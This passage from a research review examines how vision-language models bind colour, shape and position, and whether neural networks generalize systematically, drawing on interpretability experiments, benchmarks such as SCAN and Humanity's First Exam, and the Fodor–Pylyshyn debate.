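1. In layers 5 to 15, the words for each object already in the caption pick up that object's position in the image.
2. Around layers 18 to 21, a group of attention heads uses these positions to work out where the remaining object is.
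3. From about layer 21 to layer 27, other heads attend to the patches at that position and retrieve the object's colour and shape.

Position therefore does the job that binding identifiers do in text. To test this, Assouel and colleagues used images of four objects and asked for the colour of one of them. They calculated the average difference $D$ between the attention keys at two positions, A and B, and used it to exchange the positions' labels:

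$$K_A' = K_A + D, \qquad K_B' = K_B - D.$$

When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The method closely resembles Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags in LLaMA, except that here each tag stands for a place.

The position signal was weaker in images whose objects shared features. To test whether the weaker signal caused errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's vector in layer 18 with an average of vectors from images that had more distinctive objects and the missing object in the same place.

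| Arrangement | Distinctive objects | Objects that share features | Shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so a poor position signal causes many of the errors. The remaining errors may arise when the model retrieves features, or because the averaged vector is an imperfect substitute. Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the position signal.

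In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (March 2026), Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested five models from three families. They showed the models images such as a row of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. Most of the position information came from the vision encoder, which had spread it across the background as well as the squares. Swapping the vectors for the left and right squares reliably changed the answer only when the vectors for the strips of background around them were swapped too.

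The language model also has its own, weaker mechanism for computing the squares' order. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order by replacing every square's vector with that of a lone square in the middle of an image, and every background patch's vector with that of an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one in three expected by chance. With the encoder's order information removed, exchanging only the squares' vectors in the middle layers of the language model changed the answer, so the language model had computed an order itself.

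They then strengthened the encoder's position signal in ordinary photographs by adding to every image vector the directions a position probe had learned. The models had to say whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Errors corrected by random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 53% | 72% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
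| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 82% | 54.5% | 13.1% |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each question, but the gains persisted when they chose it using other images. The experiment shows that a weak position signal causes many errors about where objects are. The researchers did not test whether the same change would stop a model from swapping the colours of two shapes.

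### Pointing at one object at a time

If interference comes from processing objects together, a model should do better by processing them one at a time. Molmo, an open family of vision-language models, does something like this when it counts. It was trained to count by "pointing", or writing down the coordinates of each object before giving the total. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo's attention moves from object to object as it writes, even though the training doesn't specify where attention should go. They found that attention matches the written coordinates most closely in layer 19.

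Researchers replaced Molmo's attention pattern for one object with its pattern for another, which made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The effect peaked in layer 19, where it came from a few attention heads that the researchers call search heads. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Disabling a few of them greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect.

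Molmo normally goes through the objects in a fixed order. When the researchers used further replacements to move its attention ahead to a later object, it continued from there and skipped the ones in between. When they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, it went on to those it had not yet counted instead of starting again from that object. So the model must keep some record of how far it has got.

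Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL in two ways. One version learned to answer directly, and the other learned to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. They tested both on scenes unlike those in training:

- In the search task, every training image with a target had exactly one, among 49 distractors. Both versions were nearly perfect on new images with one target. When the test images had more targets, only the pointing version stayed accurate, although extra targets should make the task easier.
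- In the counting task, training images had at most 10 objects and test images had 11 to 15. The pointing version generalized well, while the direct version's accuracy dropped to 0%. The pointing version also coped with scenes whose objects were more varied, or less varied, than in training.
- With real photographs, pointing again generalized better to larger numbers, but both versions struggled even with the numbers they had trained on.

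The search result is stronger evidence than the counting result. In the counting task, the direct version was never trained on a correct answer above 10, so it may have learned not to give one. The pointing version numbers its points as it goes and can get the total by copying the last number. This advantage of counting in steps is different from removing interference between features.

Neither a longer prompt nor a row of dots before the answer improved the direct version enough, so extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit of pointing. The method worked best when the model wrote each object's coordinates immediately before describing its shape and colour, and less well when it wrote them afterwards or left them out. This fits the findings of Assouel and colleagues, since the model can then use the position to retrieve the features. Pointing also reduced Qwen's attention to distractors,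 and similar training helped Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5.

The method needs correct lists of points for each task, which are easy to get from computer-generated scenes but not for most tasks. Asking a model for points without this training is less reliable. Before training, Qwen counted very poorly with the same instructions. *GeoScope* (2026) cites several studies in which pointing, or listing objects before counting them, did not consistently help without training. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, however, reports that the best models often match specialized counting systems when told to locate the objects first.

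### How newer models do

The strongest models have improved greatly on the tests from 2024. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table shows their accuracy with 32 letters, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering at once | 90% |
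| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

GPT-5.5 seems to search in steps. Before answering, it wrote about five more tokens of reasoning for each extra letter when the target was present, and hardly any more when the target had a unique colour. Unlike people, who spend more time per item when the target is absent, GPT-5.5 wrote more per item when the target was present. Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate with a median of about five tokens in total, so it doesn't need to write out a search. It may search within its layers, or its codes may interfere less.

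Claude had trouble saying whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones, a task that seems simpler. When there was no tilted bar, it was right in only 51 of 100 trials. The binding problem can't explain this, because a single feature, orientation, is enough to answer the question.

Counting has improved too, but models still often miscount objects in crowded images and video. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested more than 20 models. On photographs with up to 20 objects of a named kind, Qwen3.5-397B gave the exact number 92.9% of the time. On images densely packed with symbols, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was exactly right 49% of the time and within 5% of the true number 79% of the time. Most open models were exactly right less than 10% of the time. Reasoning before answering raised the overall scores of the Qwen3.5 models by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points. *OpenVLHarness*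 (2026) found that three other common tests consist almost entirely of images with ten objects or fewer, so high scores on them can be misleading. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), people who saw ten frames of a video clip gave the exact number 90.8% of the time, while the best models did so 26.9% of the time.

Neither task shows directly whether a model gives one object's features to another. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) measured this with photographs of three to six things of the same kind, such as a row of cars. Its 9,580 questions included "What colour is the leftmost car?" and "Where is the red car?". An answer counted as misbinding if it was wrong for the object asked about but right for another in the photograph.

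| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Share of misbinding that came from a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 84.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 78.4% |
| Five open models | 54.4% to 76.7% | 13.7% to 34.0% | 77.0% to 84.7% |

Neighbours interfere more than distant objects, but the effect is smaller than it looks in the last column. About three-quarters of the groups had only three members, so choosing a wrong object at random would mean choosing a neighbour about 60% of the time. Misbinding made up only 29% of Gemini's errors, compared with 75% for LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model. Gemini more often gave a colour or position that matched none of the objects.

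More crowded photographs are much harder. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, used scenes with an average of nearly 48 other objects of the same kind as the target. A question might ask about the plant whose pot has yellow and white vertical stripes. On real photographs, the best model, GPT-5, chose the right attribute 52.8% of the time, while people scored 89.3%. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would score 34.3%. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored only 32.0%, which suggests that reasoning helped it considerably, but it made no difference to Qwen3-VL-32B.

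Among the models tested, binding errors had become uncommon in simple scenes but still occurred in crowded photographs, along with other mistakes. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

### Image resolution

Objects in crowded scenes are usually smaller, so a model may fail because it can't make them out. A vision encoder that divides an image into fixed patches can lose fine detail, which would affect a search for a letter more than a search for a colour. This loss of detail could explain some of the difference between the easy and hard searches in the 2024 experiments.

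Wick tested this by blurring the letters without changing their positions or colours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still found the target when each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. GPT-5.5 produced at least as much reasoning for sharp letters as for slightly blurred ones, so its reasoning was mainly spent on searching rather than making out shapes. Claude produced too little reasoning for a similar comparison. The test provides no evidence about weaker models, whose failures are the ones that need explaining.

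Mundra and colleagues cropped the images around each target, which made the target larger in the frame and removed some of the competing objects. Average accuracy rose from 39.5% to between 48% and 49%, still far below people's score on the full images. Some of that gain must come from having fewer competing objects, so resolution explains even less of the gap than the increase suggests. Accuracy also improved when they greyed out or erased other objects in the scene. Marking the target in the image raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average, so much of the difficulty is working out which object a long description refers to.

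In the study by Xu and colleagues, cropping reduced LLaVA-1.5's misbinding from 34.3% to 15.2% on the questions they used for this test, but Gemini's rose from 7.2% to 9.0%. Competition between objects is clearly a large problem for some models, but a closer view does not always reduce misbinding.

### False alarms and missed targets

Low accuracy in a search task can have causes other than combining features wrongly. A binding error should produce a false alarm, like the illusory conjunctions that Treisman and Schmidt found in people. If an image contains red Ls and black Ts, a model that mixes up their features should report a red T that isn't there. But GPT-4o and o4-mini almost never did this in Wick's experiment. Nearly all their errors were missed targets, which would also result from ending the search too early.

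Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, found both kinds of error. They gave the same displays of up to 256 items to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models. Conditions that were hard for people were generally hard for the models too, with a correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. When the models looked for a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares, they missed it at most 9% of the time. But when there was none, they reported one more than half the time in the largest displays, as binding errors would lead them to do. In a harder search that also involved surface texture, the same models mostly answered "absent", whether or not there was a target. Their answers seem to depend partly on a default answer that changes with the type of display, so a fair test of binding has to report false alarms and misses separately.

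### Training data

Models may also bind features poorly because their training seldom requires binding. A model that learns to match photographs with captions can usually pick the right caption by recognizing which things are present, since few captions differ only in which object has which colour. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) tested small models trained from scratch on computer-generated scenes with several objects. Like CLIP, these models have one encoder for images and one for text. Once the training data covered enough combinations, the models bound features correctly even for objects they had never encountered. They had learned a simple rule for combining features that worked across combinations, whereas CLIP's way of combining them was too complicated for a small network to reproduce.

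This result counts against the prediction that training on crowded scenes can reduce binding errors only by making a model's code conjunctive, because a conjunctive code would not have worked for new objects. The models that Haputhanthri and colleagues trained to answer directly failed on new kinds of scenes, as the theory predicts. But their training data was much narrower, with only six colour-and-shape combinations as search targets and at most 10 objects to count. Both results are compatible if shared codes cause interference only until a network learns to label which features go together. Varied data would then be an alternative to processing objects one at a time, though the evidence for it so far comes from small models and synthetic scenes.

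## Whether networks generalize systematically

A network that binds well should be able to use a familiar word or feature in new combinations. Researchers have tested this mainly with small artificial languages, which let them control which combinations a network trains on. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known of these tests.

### Learning to jump

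In SCAN, a network reads a command and has to write out the actions. The 20,910 commands are made from 13 words, and there are six actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting.

Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, half of them with an early form of attention. The table shows the best result on each test.

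| Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follow a random fifth of the commands after training on the rest | 99.8% |
| Use "turn left" in longer commands after training on it only by itself | 90.3% |
| Write 24 to 48 actions after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Use "jump" in longer commands after training on it only by itself | 1.2% |

For the last test, the networks learned "jump" only as a one-word command, along with other commands such as "run", "run twice" and "walk opposite left". They then failed at "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump" itself. A typical network had not learned that "jump" was the same kind of word as "run". Its vector for "run" was similar to its vector for "look" (0.73, where 1 means that they point the same way), but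 the closest match to "jump" scored only 0.15.

This test may seem unfair, since nothing in the training data showed that "jump" combines with other words the way "run" does. Lake and Baroni therefore added some longer commands containing "jump" to the training data. With 8 of these, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38%, and with 32 it was 88%. The networks learned the pattern only gradually, whereas a rule for "twice" that applied to any verb would have covered "jump" at once. One network correctly followed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

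Lake and Baroni found the same problem outside SCAN when they trained a network to translate short English sentences into French. The training data included "I am daxy", with a made-up French equivalent, 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight other sentences containing "daxy", such as "you are daxy" and "I am not daxy".

### What a test requires

The random test and the "jump" test gave such different results because they require different abilities. Vegner and colleagues compare tests using three levels of systematicity that Hadley proposed in 1994:

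- Weak systematicity means handling new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position.
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with other sentences embedded in them.
- Strong systematicity means handling words in positions they never occupied in training.

A learner who has seen "Mary" only as the one who loves needs strong systematicity to understand "John loves Mary". Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random test requires only the weak kind, because nearly all the parts of the test commands also occur in training. The "jump" test is meant to require the strong kind.

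A high score on SCAN doesn't prove that a network can generalize systematically. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization, and Vegner and colleagues report that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on it.

A low score on a test of generalization can understate how well a network generalizes. In the COGS test, networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. A later version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that preserved their meaning. The same networks then did much better on new sentence structures, so some of their earlier failures came from how the formulas were written.

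### Practising on many small languages

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many small languages instead of one. Each training episode contains examples from a new language, followed by questions about it. The same nonsense words recur with different meanings, so the network can't memorize what "dax" means and must infer it from the examples in its input, and its weights don't change at test time.

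Here is most of the language that Lake and Baroni used to compare the network with people:

| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | red, green, blue |
| fep | repeat the colour before it three times |
| blicket | put the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it |
| kiki | swap what comes before it with what comes after it |

"Dax fep" means red, red, red, and "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", everything before "kiki" swaps places with "lug", which gives blue, green, red, green. A fourth colour word, "zup", appears only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN. To interpret "zup fep", a learner has to treat "fep" as a rule with a variable and substitute the colour of "zup" for the variable.

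Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and 10 new phrases to interpret. People gave exactly the right sequence of coloured circles 80.7% of the time. A common mistake was to give one circle for every word, as if "fep" were another colour. Lake and Baroni also trained a small transformer, with 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 episodes. When they sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned, 82.4% were right. When they always took its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right.

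The similar scores of 82.4% and 80.7% are not strong evidence that the network works as people do. Lake and Baroni deliberately trained it on some wrong answers, of the same kinds people gave and at about the same rate. A symbolic model with similar built-in mistakes predicted people's answers equally well. The network did better than that model at predicting how 29 other people would guess the meanings of phrases without any examples. But there the network could learn from some participants' answers to predict the others', while the symbolic model had only three fixed tendencies.

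The perfect score is better evidence of systematic behaviour, and the results on SCAN support it. A standard transformer got 99.3% of the "jump" commands wrong, while a version of the new method got 0.22% wrong. The method did not help with longer sequences of actions or with the new sentence structures in COGS, where the error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni accept that meta-learning works only when a new problem resembles the ones the network was trained on, and that the network cannot produce a symbol outside its fixed vocabulary.

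### New questions in the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that had generalized best, which was trained only on correct answers. They kept the grammar and the examples but replaced the test phrases with 100 randomly generated ones. They tried each phrase with every pairing of words and colours, since a systematic learner should do equally well whether "dax" means red or green.

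| Performance on a phrase | Number of phrases |
|---|---|
| Right for every pairing | 51 |
| Right for some pairings | 24 |
| Wrong for every pairing | 25 |

One phrase that Goodale and Mascarenhas examined closely has the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". If "dax" is red and "zup" is yellow, the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. The network was right for 46% of the pairings, or 70% if one accepts a different way of grouping the words. It handled "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", and Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this difference to understanding one sentence about Ann, Bill and Claire but not another. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because every circle in the second answer is the same colour, so a network that put them in the wrong order would still be right.

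The effect of colour is more damaging. The network got the first phrase right 62% of the time when the new word meant green, but only 16% when it meant yellow. Nothing in the grammar makes yellow harder than green. Lake suggested privately that the fixed order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised overall accuracy from 46% to 64%, but accuracy still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red.

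Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the number of repetitions that "fep" stands for. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose, but not once or nine times. Repeating something once is the identity function, which Marcus used in his argument about variables. For rules outside the training range, the network could not even copy an answer already among its examples.

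Lake and Baroni had warned that the method would not extend to kinds of problem the network hadn't practised, so the failure at nine confirms a known limit. A second result is harder to explain this way. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network on rules shorter and longer than four, but none of length four, and it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times.

Woydt and colleagues independently found similar problems. Lake and Baroni had tested their method on 200 languages that did not occur in training. If we ignore which word stands for which operation, 179 of these languages use a set of operations that the network had already practised. The network's success could therefore depend partly on recognizing familiar sets.

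In the language where the network did worst, it got 41% of answers right and kept treating a word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only example containing "twice" was a phrase of the form "red thrice twice", which meant six circles. Other examples showed that "thrice" produces three circles, so a learner could infer that "twice" doubles them. Woydt and colleagues appear to have tested the version trained to imitate human errors, which would explain some mistakes but not why the network consistently confused these two words.

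Nobody has tested people on the new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not show the same failures, and it would be surprising if someone who could repeat a colour three or five times could not repeat it four times. Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a direct reply. The closest thing is a 2025 article in which Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that the gap between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before", and that people are imperfectly systematic too. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect systematicity, but it does not explain why a network should do worse with yellow than with green.

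### Behaving systematically and explaining why

Better networks might pass all of these tests. That would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge if the challenge was only to build a network that behaves systematically. But Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that the challenge was to explain why no mind can think aRb but not bRa. If they are right, no test score is enough to meet it.

The comparison with humans also serves a different purpose in each reading. Lake and Baroni want to predict what people do, including their mistakes, so a network that reproduces those mistakes is a better model than one that never makes any. Fodor and Pylyshyn were interested in the underlying ability, which mistakes can hide. If a network is a model of performance, it doesn't need to be perfectly systematic, but imitating performance doesn't explain the ability.

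Meta-learning could still be part of an explanation. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may become more systematic through practice, though they do not claim that their training procedure resembles childhood. This would answer the challenge only if practising some abilities reliably produced the related ones. The experiment without rules of length four counts against that, because the network did not acquire an ability that its practice languages left out. It seems to need training that covers the full range of abilities. A defender could say that human languages leave out few abilities, so the method would work for children. But that would not explain why human languages are so systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed to the systematicity of human thought.

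Vegner and colleagues want researchers to look inside networks as well as test their behaviour. They describe a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted the next turn extremely well despite having a poor model of the city. Its predictions implied roads that do not exist, and it gave far fewer valid routes when researchers forced it to take detours.

Conversely, a network may have systematic representations without using them, just as a child who knows that a hidden toy still exists may fail to look for it because of a distraction. Vegner and colleagues cite an experiment by Kobayashi and others in which a transformer solved problems that depended on several hidden variables. The researchers could decode the variables from its activity with probes, but the transformer failed on new kinds of problem because it did not use them. It succeeded only when the researchers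 added a second network that received the variables directly. The original transformer's failure therefore did not show that the variables were absent.

### Current models on simple questions

Testing today's large models for strong systematicity is difficult because researchers usually do not know which words and combinations appeared in the models' training data. In 2023, GPT-4 got 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but much stronger models have since replaced it. Newer evidence comes from testing whether a model that can solve an easy problem also solves close variants of it every time.

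*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 136 families of four questions each. The tasks include counting objects in a picture, following simple instructions and reversing strings of letters. Within a family, the names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture may change, but the logic and the intended difficulty stay the same. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

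The main score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each. If it got question $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers scores 5/15, or one third, for that family. The table shows the five best models.

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
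|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average in the last column is 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because even a model that was right 99% of the time, with random errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. At 97%, close to the average of these five models on one try, the figure would be 61%. The models do much better than 61% because their errors are concentrated on particular questions.

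Those concentrated errors matter most for systematicity. Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the lost score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from answers that varied between runs. Varying answers could be slips in using an ability the model has, but a model that always solves three variants and always fails the fourth looks more like a mind that understands aRb but not bRa. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 answers to that variant were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined.

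The models may still have a general method. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and one picture can be harder to make out than another that requires the same reasoning. About 16% of the failures, for example, involved objects that were partly hidden or overlapping. The nine best models were right all 16 times on 83% to 97% of text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% of families with images.

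GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on questions about arithmetic and rules for manipulating symbols, which are the closest to SCAN. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on these questions with little reasoning before answering and 97.5% with more, but its score on visual questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Current models can therefore follow simple rules very consistently when they work through the steps, which the networks of 2017 could not do.

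In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. These errors are closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. A system that responded only to the structure of a question would not be misled by its resemblance to a famous one. People make such mistakes too. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

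The test is also a limited measure of systematicity. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered incorrectly, so the scores understate how well models do on ordinary easy questions. Because the families were not built around words or combinations missing from the models' training, even a perfect score would not establish strong systematicity in Hadley's sense.

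### How consistent people are

Kelly and colleagues measured people's accuracy but not their consistency. Four people each answered the original question in every family once, but none of the variants. With only pen and paper or a blank notepad, they were right 90.8% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before this and other checks, accuracy was 80.3%.

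If people had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, and their errors were independent, they would get all four variants right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each. The true figure could be higher, because a few careless people or a few difficult questions may account for most of the errors. But the data don't support assuming that people would score close to 100% on the test the models took.

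People and models also fail at different things. On the original questions, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had some of their lowest scores on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. A classicist could blame the human errors on carelessness or limited memory, but the same explanation could apply to a model whose answers vary from one run to the next.

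A better comparison would test the same people on all four variants several times, far enough apart that they don't remember their answers. If their mistakes moved from one variant to another while a model kept failing on the same one, the model would have a gap that people lack. If people also always got particular variants wrong, the models' fixed errors would be much weaker evidence that models are less systematic than people.
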